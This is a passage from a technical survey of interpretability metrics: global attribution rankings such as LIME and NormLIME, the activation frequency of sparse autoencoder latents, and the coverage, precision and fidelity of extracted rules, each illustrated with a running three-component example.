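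They proposed two alternatives. Their *average importance* ignores frequency and uses only the average size of a feature's non-zero attributions. Their *homogeneity-weighted importance* multiplies LIME's score by a weight that depends on how a feature's attributions spread over the classes, from 1 for the most concentrated feature to 0 for the most widely spread.

To test the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues removed words from each document in order of global importance and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, which tests output reliance. One network classified the sentiment of short reviews and another sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. For both, LIME's score did only slightly better than removing words at random, and the first few words it chose had no more effect than random ones. The average and the homogeneity-weighted score both did clearly better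 than LIME's score, with the average slightly ahead on the reviews and the homogeneity-weighted score ahead on the newsgroup posts.

The result counts against mean absolute attribution as a ranking for text, but the test favours the average because it removes the same number of words from every document, so a word gets no credit for occurring in many of them. The study also did not test normalisation within each input, although its argument that attribution sizes are not comparable between inputs suggests it could help.

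Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, did normalise within each input. Their score multiplies the absolute weight of a feature by its share of all the weights in the same explanation, and averages the product over the explanations that use the feature:

$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|}\sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of input $i$, and $E_j$ is the set of inputs where that weight is not zero. Despite the name, the scores do not add up to 1, so they are not shares. A version for a single class uses only the inputs that the model assigns to that class.

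These scores rank the components of the running example very differently. The table uses the contributions as the local weights and flagged and unflagged as the two classes.

| Score | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's score as given by van der Linden and colleagues | 22.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 | A, B, C |
| LIME's score as given by Ahern and colleagues | 15.8 | 30.0 | 31.6 | C, B, A |
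| Average importance | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | C, B, A |
| Homogeneity-weighted importance | 0 | 17.3 | 10.0 | B, C, A |
| NormLIME | 0.45 | 2.57 | 9.52 | C, B, A |

The two papers give different formulas for LIME's score. Ahern and colleagues square the weights before summing them, which favours components with a few large weights and reverses the ranking. A has a homogeneity-weighted score of exactly zero because it is the only component active in both classes. C ranks first under NormLIME because that score does not depend on how often a component is active, and C would score about the same if it were active on only one input.

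Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They showed 83 people pictures of the pixels each method marked as important for a digit, and asked which picture best highlighted what distinguishes that digit from the others. NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods 151 and 132. These votes mostly measure whether the pictures match human ideas about digits.

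Ahern and colleagues also removed the lowest-ranked pixels and retrained the network. Removing the half ranked lowest by NormLIME or by SHAP did not increase error, but SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME when 60% or more of the pixels were removed. For the network's internal features, removing the 80% that NormLIME ranked lowest did not increase error. Ahern and colleagues say that retraining measures how important features are for the task, not how much one trained model relies on them. A retrained network may learn to use whatever remains.

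Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, kept several explanations instead of reducing everything to one. Their method, Global Attribution Mapping, has four steps:

1. Turn the absolute attributions on each input into shares of that input's total.
2. Treat each set of shares as a weighted ranking of the features, and compute a distance between every pair of rankings.
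3. Sort the inputs into $K$ clusters. The algorithm, K-medoids, picks $K$ actual inputs as centres and assigns every other input to the nearest.
4. Report the shares at each centre and the number of inputs in its cluster.

They tested it on artificial data with two features, where only the first was informative for half of the inputs and only the second for the other half. With LIME attributions, the method found two clusters. At the centre of one, with 953 inputs, the first feature had 93% of the attribution. At the centre of the other, with 1,047 inputs, the second feature had 95%. Averaging across the clusters would give about 47% for the first feature and 53% for the second, which would be equally consistent with a model that used both features on every input. When the first feature was informative for 75% of the inputs, the clusters contained 72% and 28% of the inputs.

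The results were less stable with other attribution methods. With Integrated Gradients, the balanced data split into clusters of 610 and 1,390, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that the sizes varied greatly with the baseline. A cluster's size is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many inputs a model treats in a certain way. The practical benefit is also uncertain. When Ibrahim and colleagues showed 55 credit modellers this method's output and LIME's global explanation, almost equal numbers preferred the first, preferred the second, and had no preference.

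The distance can also miss rare components. One of the two versions that Ibrahim and colleagues offer is

$$\sum_{i<j} w_i\, w_j\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the two inputs rank } i \text{ and } j \text{ in opposite orders}]$$

where $w_i$ is the product of feature $i$'s shares on the two inputs. A feature with a share of zero on either input drops out. In the running example, any two inputs have at most one component in common unless they belong to the same group, so this distance is zero between all 1,000 inputs. The other version separates the 890 ordinary inputs from the rest but still puts B's inputs at distance zero from C's. C's ten inputs could then disappear into B's cluster.

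### Recent uses

Researchers now often use shares to study which medium a network depends on. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, studied six models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. They added up the absolute Shapley values of all audio features over every word or word fragment the model produced, then divided by the same sum for audio and video together. As they added noise to the sound, the models relied more on the video. But even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, audio's share was still 38% to 46%, which they interpret as a persistent bias towards audio.

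A falling audio share could come from smaller audio contributions, larger video contributions or both, and the share alone cannot show which. Because the values are absolute, audio that misleads the model also counts in full. To test loss reliance, Cappellazzo and colleagues also ran an ablation with clean sound. Removing the video hardly changed the error rate, while removing the audio multiplied it by 10 to 100 for most models.

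*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) uses the same formula for audio and text, and treats a share of 0.5 as perfect balance. The same objections apply to that interpretation, as does the problem of splitting. If one medium has more tokens and their contributions partly cancel, its share goes up.

Some normalisations discard negative attributions. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) sets them to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, on the grounds that negative values are unreliable and that this method worked best in its experiments. In the running example, setting negative attributions to zero before averaging and dividing by the sum would halve A's score, and the shares would again be 38.5%, 46.2% and 15.4%.

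*Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025) divides each feature's column in the attribution matrix by the column's length, the square root of its summed squares, before looking for groups of related features. This makes sense for comparing patterns across inputs, but it would make a ranking by importance misleading. If a component contributes the same amount $s$ on $k$ inputs, the column's length is $s\sqrt{k}$, so dividing by it cancels $s$ and leaves only the frequency.

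### When to normalise

Normalisation helps most when the original units differ. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rescales a neural network's attributions to a norm of 1 before averaging them with the explanations of two other kinds of model, because the model with the largest numbers could otherwise dominate the average. Shares of total attribution also work well for showing how one model's attribution is divided among a fixed list of features.

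*Which Modality Decides?* (2026), a study of classifiers that combine images and text, sets a good example. It normalises absolute attributions only for its charts, keeps the signed values for analysis, and warns that absolute values hide signs and cancellation.

A reviewer who publishes shares of the sum should also publish the raw total. With a total of 0.9, readers can recover A's score of 0.5 from its 55.6% share, and can see whether a later change in B's share came from a change in B's own score. If shares are normalised within each input, the report also needs each component's raw mean, because the calculation discards the size of each input's attributions before averaging, and the total alone can't restore it.

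## What does activation frequency say about an internal unit?

Activation frequency ignores how strongly a unit responds and records only how often it responds. Let $a_{ij}$ be the activation of unit $j$ on input $i$, and let $\theta_j$ be the threshold above which the unit counts as firing. Over $n$ inputs, the frequency is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} > \theta_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In the running example, the frequencies are 100% for A, 10% for B and 1% for C. Work on sparse autoencoders often uses the names *density* or *firing rate* for the same quantity.

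### Threshold, counting and corpus

A threshold that is too low counts noise as firing. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose raw score is high when its pattern is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the pattern is absent. Suppose the pattern occurs on 1% of tokens and the raw score is slightly above zero on a fifth of the other tokens. The latent's frequency is then about 21% with a threshold of zero, but 1% with a threshold just above the noise.

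Their remedy is the JumpReLU function, which sets raw scores below a threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public suite of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses this function with a separate learned threshold for each latent. BatchTopK autoencoders get a single threshold for all latents after training, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) picks this threshold so that the expected number of active latents equals a target. Even a count of every activation above zero therefore depends on a threshold that the autoencoder has already applied.

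Activation frequency can be very different when counted by document instead of by token. Suppose a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each. If its firings are independent, it fires at least once in 63% of documents. If they come in runs of 100 tokens, it fires in only about 1% of documents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports runs like this, in latents that fire on long consecutive stretches of text.

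Activation frequency also depends on the corpus, since a latent for legal citations will fire more often on court opinions than on recipes. A reported frequency should therefore come with the threshold, the unit of counting and the corpus.

### Dead, rare and dense units

A *dead* unit never or almost never fires. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) calls a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of the latents died. Gao and colleagues greatly reduced this share by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by adding a training term that makes dead latents reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, 7% were dead.

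Other researchers define dead latents much more loosely. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) counts a latent as dead unless it fires on more than one token in 10,000, measured on 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens. By this standard, 58% of the latents in a public autoencoder for Pythia-410m, a small open language model, are dead. The 58% is not comparable with the 7%, because a latent that fires once in 20,000 tokens would be dead by this definition but would fire about 500 times in 10 million tokens. Sarkar and Deka attribute the high figure to that autoencoder rather than to the language model, which seems right.

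Most latents that activate at all do so rarely, because the frequencies of all latents add up to the average number of latents active on a token. If an autoencoder has 131,072 latents and 128 are active on each token, the average frequency is about 0.1%.

*Dense* latents fire on a large share of tokens, usually defined as more than 10%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in an autoencoder with about 131,000 were this frequent, or fewer than 80. Eighty such latents would still add at least eight active latents per token on average. Dense latents also tended to be less interpretable than others, which led some researchers to suspect that they were an artefact of training.

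### How the training rule shapes frequencies

Training has to keep most latents inactive on any given token, and there are several ways to do this. The table shows the penalty each one applies to a latent, averaged over tokens, where $\lambda$ sets its strength.

| Rule | Average cost of a latent | Effect on the total of all frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | $\lambda$ × frequency × average size when active | lowers it indirectly |
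| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | $\lambda$ × frequency | lowers it directly |
| TopK | none | fixes it at $k$ |

The L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the activations, so training can reduce it by making latents activate more weakly as well as less often. This causes shrinkage, where active latents are systematically too weak. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this on a small artificial model by keeping each autoencoder's choice of active latents and re-optimising only their sizes. The sizes rose by 22.5% on average in an autoencoder trained with L1 but hardly changed in one trained with TopK.

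The L0 penalty is the same for every firing, weak or strong. It therefore penalises a latent that fires strongly on half of all tokens relatively less than the L1 penalty does. This may be why Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more dense latents in JumpReLU autoencoders than in Gated ones, which they trained with L1 penalties. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that, in practice, reaching a particular number of active latents with the L0 penalty takes a lot of trial and error.

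TopK keeps the $k$ largest raw scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. A latent's frequency then depends on the other latents, because the same raw score can be among the top $k$ on one token and not on the next. TopK also produced more dense latents than the Gated type. Smaller changes to training can also affect frequency. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* modifies the TopK rule so that one autoencoder works at many values of $k$, and this shifts the frequencies towards lower values. A difference in frequency between two autoencoders may therefore be unrelated to the model they describe.

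### Why frequency does not measure effect

Setting a unit to zero changes nothing on inputs where it was already zero, so this ablation can change the output on at most a fraction $F_j$ of inputs, where $F_j$ is the unit's activation frequency. For a language model, this limit holds when counting whole inputs, since a latent that fires on one token can affect later ones. In the running example, ablation can change the output on at most 1,000 inputs for A, 100 for B and ten for C, although only C affects the flags.

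A formula shows what is missing. Let $F$ without a subscript be the model's output, and let $d_j$ be the direction that latent $j$ adds to the model's activations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) approximates the effect of a small edit by multiplying the edit by the gradient of the output and averaging over prompts. When the edit removes latent $j$, this becomes

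$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[a_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla F)\bigr] \;=\; -\,F_j \times \mathbb{E}\bigl[a_j\,(d_j\cdot\nabla F)\,\big|\,j\text{ fires}\bigr]$$

Frequency is only the first factor. The second depends on how strongly the latent fires, $a_j$, and how sensitive the output is to its direction, $d_j\cdot\nabla F$. If that direction does not affect later layers, the second factor is zero even for a latent that fires on every token. The formula may be inaccurate for a large edit, because the gradient can change during the edit.

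To separate the effect of a latent's decoder direction from the effect of when it fires, Sarkar and Deka shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They left the encoder unchanged, so every latent still fired on exactly the same tokens. The number of latents that passed their test for an effect on the output fell from 328 to 170.

### The causal dimensionality study

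That test uses a version of mean absolute attribution. For each latent, Sarkar and Deka multiply the activation by the gradient of a measure of change in the model's output distribution, take the absolute value and average over prompts. A latent counts as causal if this score reaches a fixed cut-off, which they set at the 98th percentile for their smallest Gemma autoencoder. About 328 of that autoencoder's 16,384 latents (the top 2%) are causal by construction, so only the counts at other widths are informative.

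They compared causal membership with firing probability, the fraction of tokens on which a latent's activation is positive. The comparison covered 20 autoencoders of four types: TopK, standard ReLU, Gated and p-anneal (whose sparsity penalty changes during training). Before running the test, they set a target of 0.70 for the rank correlation.

| Autoencoders | Rank correlation between firing probability and causal membership |
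|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.24 |
| TopK | +0.74 |
| Gated, p-anneal and standard ReLU | −0.70 to −0.10 |

In three of the four types, latents that fired less often were more likely to be causal. This is surprising because the score averages over all tokens, including those where the latent doesn't fire, so frequent latents should score higher. If the correlations compare individual latents, the rare ones must have had much larger effects when they fired.

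Sarkar and Deka regard TopK as a structural exception. A TopK latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the largest, so latents that fire often also tend to have large activations. Because the score rises with activation size, it also correlates with frequency. This explanation is plausible, although they report no experiment that isolates the mechanism. If they are right, even the +0.74 correlation comes from activation size and would not make frequency a good measure of effect.

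The exact correlations deserve some caution. If a fraction $q$ of latents are labelled causal and the rest are not, the rank correlation between the label and a frequency without ties cannot exceed $\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$ in absolute value. For $q$ = 2%, this limit is just under 0.25. Correlations of +0.74 and −0.70 would need about a quarter of the latents to be causal, unless they compare something other than single latents and yes-or-no labels. It is unclear from the paper's description which is the case. The score is also an estimate. Its rank correlation was 0.84 with activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another run, but only 0.36 with setting latents to zero.

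The study's main result supports the same conclusion. As the autoencoders grew from 16,384 latents to 1,048,576, the number that fired on more than one token in 10,000 rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number of causal latents rose 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. Most of the extra active latents did not have a large enough effect to count as causal. But with a cut-off for causal effects ten times lower, the causal count grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active latents, and the result failed a robustness check that Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance.

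### What dense latents do

Sun and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B, mostly with *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, whether dense latents are just noise. They defined a latent as dense if its activation frequency exceeds 0.1.

They first tested whether training creates dense latents by accident. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the activations of layer 25, then erased the directions of its dense latents from those activations. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned virtually no dense latents. As a control, they erased the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents instead, and the new autoencoder learned dense latents as before. The result was the same for two autoencoder sizes. The number of dense latents also levelled off early in training, and longer training did not remove them.

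This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, but the model may not use it, since activations can contain patterns that do not affect later layers.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. An active latent can only be positive, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Two latents that each fire on half of the tokens may therefore represent one quantity that is always present.

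Sun and colleagues then looked for functions, with evidence of varying strength:

- Some dense latents track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text. This rests on correlations between position and the strength of the latent's direction in the activations.
- In layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that share a first letter. This rests on the decoder weights, which show what the latents would promote.
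- Some influence how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, known as the output's entropy. Ablating certain latents of this kind changed the entropy much more than ablating random latents did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step.
- Some pairs appear to track the current topic, with a different meaning in each text. Adding one latent's direction during generation often moved the continuation towards the topic on which that latent had fired earlier in the same text.

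For the last group, another language model classified each continuation by the topic it resembled. On the 11 pairs with the best results, the model labelled 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents could instead represent some general property that is hard to describe.

The interventions support a causal role only for the entropy and topic groups, and some latents that resembled the entropy group had a negligible effect on entropy when ablated. Together, the categories explain less than half of the dense latents, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Density alone is therefore not a reason to discard a latent or to assume that it matters.

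### Active latents and influential latents

In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring latents. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the model's output and averages the result over the input tokens, while the other method uses the average activation alone. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly about short passages, set the top-ranked latents to zero on every token, and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

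| Latents set to zero | Chosen by average activation | Chosen by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Bottom 10 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

Removing the ten most active latents left more than nine in ten answers intact, while removing the ten that GradSAE chose broke almost half. Removing latents at the bottom of either ranking had little effect, although those latents were active.

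The test favours GradSAE because it measures the effect of setting a latent to zero, which GradSAE's score approximates. The size of the gap is still informative. Average activation reflects how strongly a latent activates as well as how often, so it contains more information than frequency alone, yet it missed many of the latents that the answers depended on. It does not measure how the rest of the model responds to a latent.

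*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared latents tied to a single token with random latents of matching activation size at the same positions. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the target token's score, while ablating the matched latents had almost no effect on it.

### Latents that do not fire when expected

Bal's audit, published in July 2026, examined a different error. The encoder determines whether a latent fires when a feature is present, so the latent's decoder direction doesn't show this. Yet researchers often say that an autoencoder has found a feature if one of its decoder directions points almost the same way as the feature's direction.

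Bal built a small artificial model with known features, 22 of which it represented well. He trained two TopK autoencoders on it, a good one and a deliberately poor one, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction. He then presented each feature alone in 500 inputs. Of the 22 matched latents, 2 never fired in the good autoencoder and 17 never fired in the poor one. Ablating these silent latents had no effect because their activations were already zero, and Bal calls them causally inert.

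The paper's abstract describes the 17 as 77% of the features that pass the usual standard for a match, but its main text identifies only one of them as passing. A second run, with a stricter procedure for reproducibility, gives a fairer figure for the poor autoencoder. In that run, 3 of its 18 passing matches were inert. For the good autoencoder, 2 of 22 were again inert.

The good autoencoder has two inert matches because the model stored some features in pairs, as opposite ends of a single direction, and the autoencoder learned one latent for each direction. For example, latent 78 fired every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was, although its direction matched both almost perfectly apart from the sign. Its overall frequency would look normal because feature 1 keeps it active, so its failure to fire for feature 8 shows up only in its frequency on inputs that contain feature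 8.

If a latent has an activation frequency of zero on a set of inputs, ablating it has no effect on those inputs, but steering with it can still change the model's behaviour. When Bal pushed the activations in the direction opposite to latent 78's, feature 8 rose in the output and little else changed.

These numbers come from a tiny model, so they aren't reliable estimates of the rates in real ones. Bal also tried the audit on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only seven concepts had a good enough match, even by a looser standard, and one of the seven matched latents never fired.

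### What frequency is good for

Activation frequency is most directly useful for finding dead units. A latent that never fires on a large and suitable sample can't serve as a monitor for anything in that sample, and a high share of dead latents may indicate a problem with the autoencoder. The larger the sample, the more tightly zero firings bound the latent's true frequency. Bal's audit suggests that reviewers who plan to monitor a concept would benefit from measuring the latent's frequency on inputs where the concept is present, which takes much less compute than ablation.

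Frequency also helps in choosing controls. A latent that fires on 20% of inputs has many more chances to change an output than one that fires on 0.01%, so comparing it with randomly chosen latents, most of which rarely fire, would exaggerate its importance. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tests latents in a physics model by writing their activations into other events, and uses latents with matching firing rates as controls. It calls a latent causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effects of the controls and is specific to the concept in question.

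Activation frequency can also confound comparisons between autoencoders, because wider ones have different frequency distributions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) studies how reliably latents fire on text similar to the examples that define them. Latents in wider autoencoders were less reliable on average, even after they were reweighted to equalise the frequency distributions, so frequency differences did not explain the result.

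Frequencies can also reveal drift between corpora. If C's frequency in the running example rises from 1% to 3% between two review samples and the model is the same, the inputs have changed. The comparison requires the same autoencoder, threshold and unit of counting both times. A stable frequency is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because retraining could change how later layers use a unit's output without changing when the unit fires.

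## What does rule coverage say about a rule?

Rule coverage is the share of inputs on which a rule fires, so it is similar to activation frequency. But a rule also states an output, such as "refuse", which can be wrong for the inputs the rule covers. Coverage should therefore be reported with at least one other number, and even then a useless rule can score very well.

### One rule

Let $R(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ meets the rule's conditions and 0 otherwise. Let $y_R$ be the output that the rule states, and $f(x)$ the model's output. Over $n$ inputs, coverage and precision are

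$$\mathrm{cov}(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{prec}(R) = \frac{\sum_{i} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_R]}{\sum_{i} R(x_i)}$$

Precision here compares the rule's predictions with the model's, not with the correct answers, so a rule can have perfect precision even if the model is often wrong.

Class-conditional coverage counts only the inputs to which the model gives a particular output $y$:

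$$\mathrm{cov}(R \mid y) = \frac{\sum_{i} R(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y]}$$

When $y$ is the output that the rule states, this is also known as recall. It follows from the other two measures and the base rate $b$, the share of all inputs that get that output:

$$\mathrm{cov}(R \mid y_R) = \frac{\mathrm{prec}(R)\times\mathrm{cov}(R)}{b}$$

### The base rate

The system in the running example flags 10 of its 1,000 inputs, so the base rate is 1% for "flag" and 99% for "do not flag". Here are four rules for the system.

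| Rule | Coverage | Precision | Coverage of flagged inputs | Coverage of unflagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If C fires, flag | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| If B does not fire, do not flag | 90% | 98.9% | 100% | 89.9% |
| If B fires, do not flag | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Always: do not flag | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The rule about C covers every flagged input and no others, so together with a default of "do not flag" it reproduces the system exactly, even though its low coverage makes it look minor.

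The rule "if B does not fire, do not flag" covers 90 times as many inputs and is right on 98.9% of them. Always answering "do not flag" is right 99% of the time, so the condition about B makes the rule slightly worse than having no condition. All ten flagged inputs are among the 900 on which B does not fire. The opposite condition, "if B fires", has 100% precision but is just as uninformative about how the system works, because B never decides a flag.

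So a reviewer has to interpret coverage and precision relative to the base rate. The simplest way is to divide precision by the base rate, which gives 100 for the rule about C and 0.999 for "if B does not fire, do not flag".

Another way is to use only class-conditional figures. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules whose conditions are thresholds on a network's hidden units. It chooses each threshold by its purity, which is the share of a class on which the unit fires plus the share of all other inputs on which it does not. A condition unrelated to the class scores 1, however common the class is, and a perfect condition scores 2. C scores 2 for flags. The condition "B does not fire" scores only 0.90 for "do not flag", because it holds on 89.9% of the unflagged inputs and on every flagged one.

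Purity does not replace precision, though. A condition that holds on all ten flagged inputs and on 99 of the 990 others has a purity of 1.9, which is close to perfect. But a rule that flags every input meeting this condition would be wrong on 99 of the 109 inputs it covers.

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, build a correction for the base rate into the rules themselves. They fit a decision tree to a network's predictions and turn each path through the tree into a rule. When fitting the tree, they penalise mistakes on rare classes more heavily. By default, the penalty for classifying an input of class $i$ as class $j$ is $(N_i + N_j)/N_i$, where $N_i$ is the number of inputs in class $i$. In the running example, the penalty is 100 for a missed flag and 1.01 for a false flag.

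Under these costs, a two-class tree gives each group of inputs the label with the higher class-conditional coverage there. The group where B does not fire holds 100% of the flagged inputs and 89.9% of the others. Labelling it "do not flag" would cost 1,000 and labelling it "flag" would cost 899, so the rule becomes "if B does not fire, flag", with a precision of 1.1%. A real tree could avoid this by splitting on C first, but a correction that helps a tree find rare outputs can still make some of its rules poor descriptions of what the model usually does.

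### Rule sets, overlap and fidelity

A rule set covers an input if at least one of its rules does. For rules $R_1, \dots, R_m$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(R_1,\dots,R_m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_k R_k(x_i)$$

The overlap of two rules is the share of inputs that both cover:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(R_1, R_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_1(x_i)\,R_2(x_i)$$

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule set gives the model's output. If $g(x)$ is the answer the rule set produces,

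$$\mathrm{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

Suppose a rule set contains "if C fires, flag" and "if B does not fire, do not flag". The first rule covers 1% of the inputs and the second covers 90%, including all those covered by the first, so the set covers 90%. The rules disagree on the inputs they share, which are the ten flagged inputs. Neither rule covers the hundred inputs on which B fires. The set's fidelity therefore depends on how someone resolves the conflicts and which output they assign to the uncovered inputs.

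| Which rule wins on an overlap | Uncovered inputs count as errors | Uncovered inputs get "do not flag" |
|---|---|---|
| The more precise one | 90% | 100% |
| The one with more coverage | 89% | 99% |

The same two rules can have any of four fidelities, depending on the tie-breaking rule and the default answer. Two of these are below the 99% that a constant answer would get. A reported fidelity is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the tie-breaking rule and the default.

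Full coverage is usually easy to get. Kopanja and colleagues compared six extraction methods on networks trained on eight datasets, and measured the coverage of the whole rule set, which they call completeness. Four of the methods covered every input. Rules taken from a decision tree always do, because every input reaches a leaf. REFNE was one of the two methods that left gaps, which Kopanja and colleagues attribute to its limit of three features per rule. Completeness can show that a method leaves gaps, but it could not rank the four methods with full coverage.

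Fidelity can also hide the base-rate problem, as *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper extracts rules from language models that judge whether a text is harmful. Its method, GloVE, starts from local explanations. For example, a judge might call a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful *because* of distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context. GloVE then merges similar reasons into general rules. The paper compares GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a list of rules to the words of the text.

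For one judge, a version of LlamaGuard, fidelity is reported both as plain agreement and as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Dataset | Agreement, GloVE | Agreement, GELPE | F1, GloVE | F1, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

On BeaverTails, the two rule sets agree with the judge equally often. If the F1 score is for the answer "harmful", the figures imply that GELPE's rules and the judge both labelled only about 3% of the texts harmful, against about 32% for GloVE's rules. Nearly all of the agreement for GELPE's rules would then come from texts that both labelled harmless. On OpenAIMod, the rule set with the higher agreement has the much lower F1. Someone who wants to know what makes the judge label a text harmful would pick the wrong rule set by looking at agreement alone.

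### Extracted rules and built-in rules

So far, all the rules have been descriptions that someone extracted from a finished model. Some models, however, consist of rules. In RuleFit, a method from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, the prediction is a weighted sum:

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\, r_k(x)$$

Each rule $r_k(x)$ is 1 if its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. For example, one rule covers people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are either single or living unmarried with a partner. This rule raises the predicted odds of going to bars and night clubs.

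When a built-in rule fires, the model adds $a_k$ to the score. The rule's coverage therefore measures how often the model uses it, and deleting the rule changes the score by $a_k$ on exactly the inputs it covers. This does not necessarily change the decision, as component A shows.

Overlap is also less of a problem for built-in rules, because their coefficients add up. RuleFit's rules overlap a lot. It takes them from many small decision trees, making one rule from every node except the root. Each node's rule includes all the conditions of the nodes above it, so whenever it fires, their rules fire too. If one rule adds 2 to the score and a narrower rule below it subtracts 2, they cancel out on every input the narrower rule covers. So even for built-in rules, coverage shows that a rule took part in the calculation but not that it made a net difference.

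An extracted rule has a weaker connection to the model. When it fires, the input meets conditions under which the model usually gives a certain output, but that output may not depend on those conditions. Suppose the ten inputs on which C fires are also the only ones from a particular branch office. The rule "if the input is from that office, flag" then has the same coverage, precision and fidelity as the rule about C, although the model does not use the office at all. No count over this sample can separate the two rules, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing the office while leaving C unchanged.

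The rules in *NEUROLOGIC* fall in between. Their conditions describe the activity of the network's own units, but a separate decision tree, not the network, combines the conditions into a rule. To find out what a unit responds to in text, Geng and colleagues mask a keyword and check whether the unit stops firing. This intervention tests what makes the condition true, not whether the network's answer depends on the rule.

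### Anchors

Much current usage of coverage and precision goes back to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018). They were worried about explanations that do not show where they apply. In their example, a local explanation of one film review gives the word "not" a positive influence because the review contains "not bad". A reader might wrongly expect "not" to have the same influence in another review.

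An anchor is a rule that holds for one input and is enough, with high probability, to fix the model's output. An example is "If the review contains *not* and *bad*, predict positive." An anchor doesn't apply to inputs that don't meet its conditions.

Many rules could qualify, including very long ones that fit only a single input. So the method looks for the rule with the most coverage among those that are precise enough:

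$$\max_A\ \mathrm{cov}(A) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P\bigl(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is the precision threshold, 0.95 in their examples, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong about the precision, which can only be estimated by sampling. The basic search starts with an empty rule, which covers every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it tests the candidate conditions on sampled inputs, using most of the samples on the leading candidates, and keeps the most precise one. It stops when the rule is precise enough. This version never calculates coverage and relies on the fact that short rules tend to cover more inputs.

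Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor's coverage and precision over a perturbation distribution, which generates altered inputs, so coverage is not always a share of real inputs. For text, they replace words in the original sentence with similar words of the same type, so a coverage of 20% would mean that the anchor applies to a fifth of the variations on that sentence. For tabular data, they draw the values from a validation set, which is much closer to measuring coverage over a review sample.

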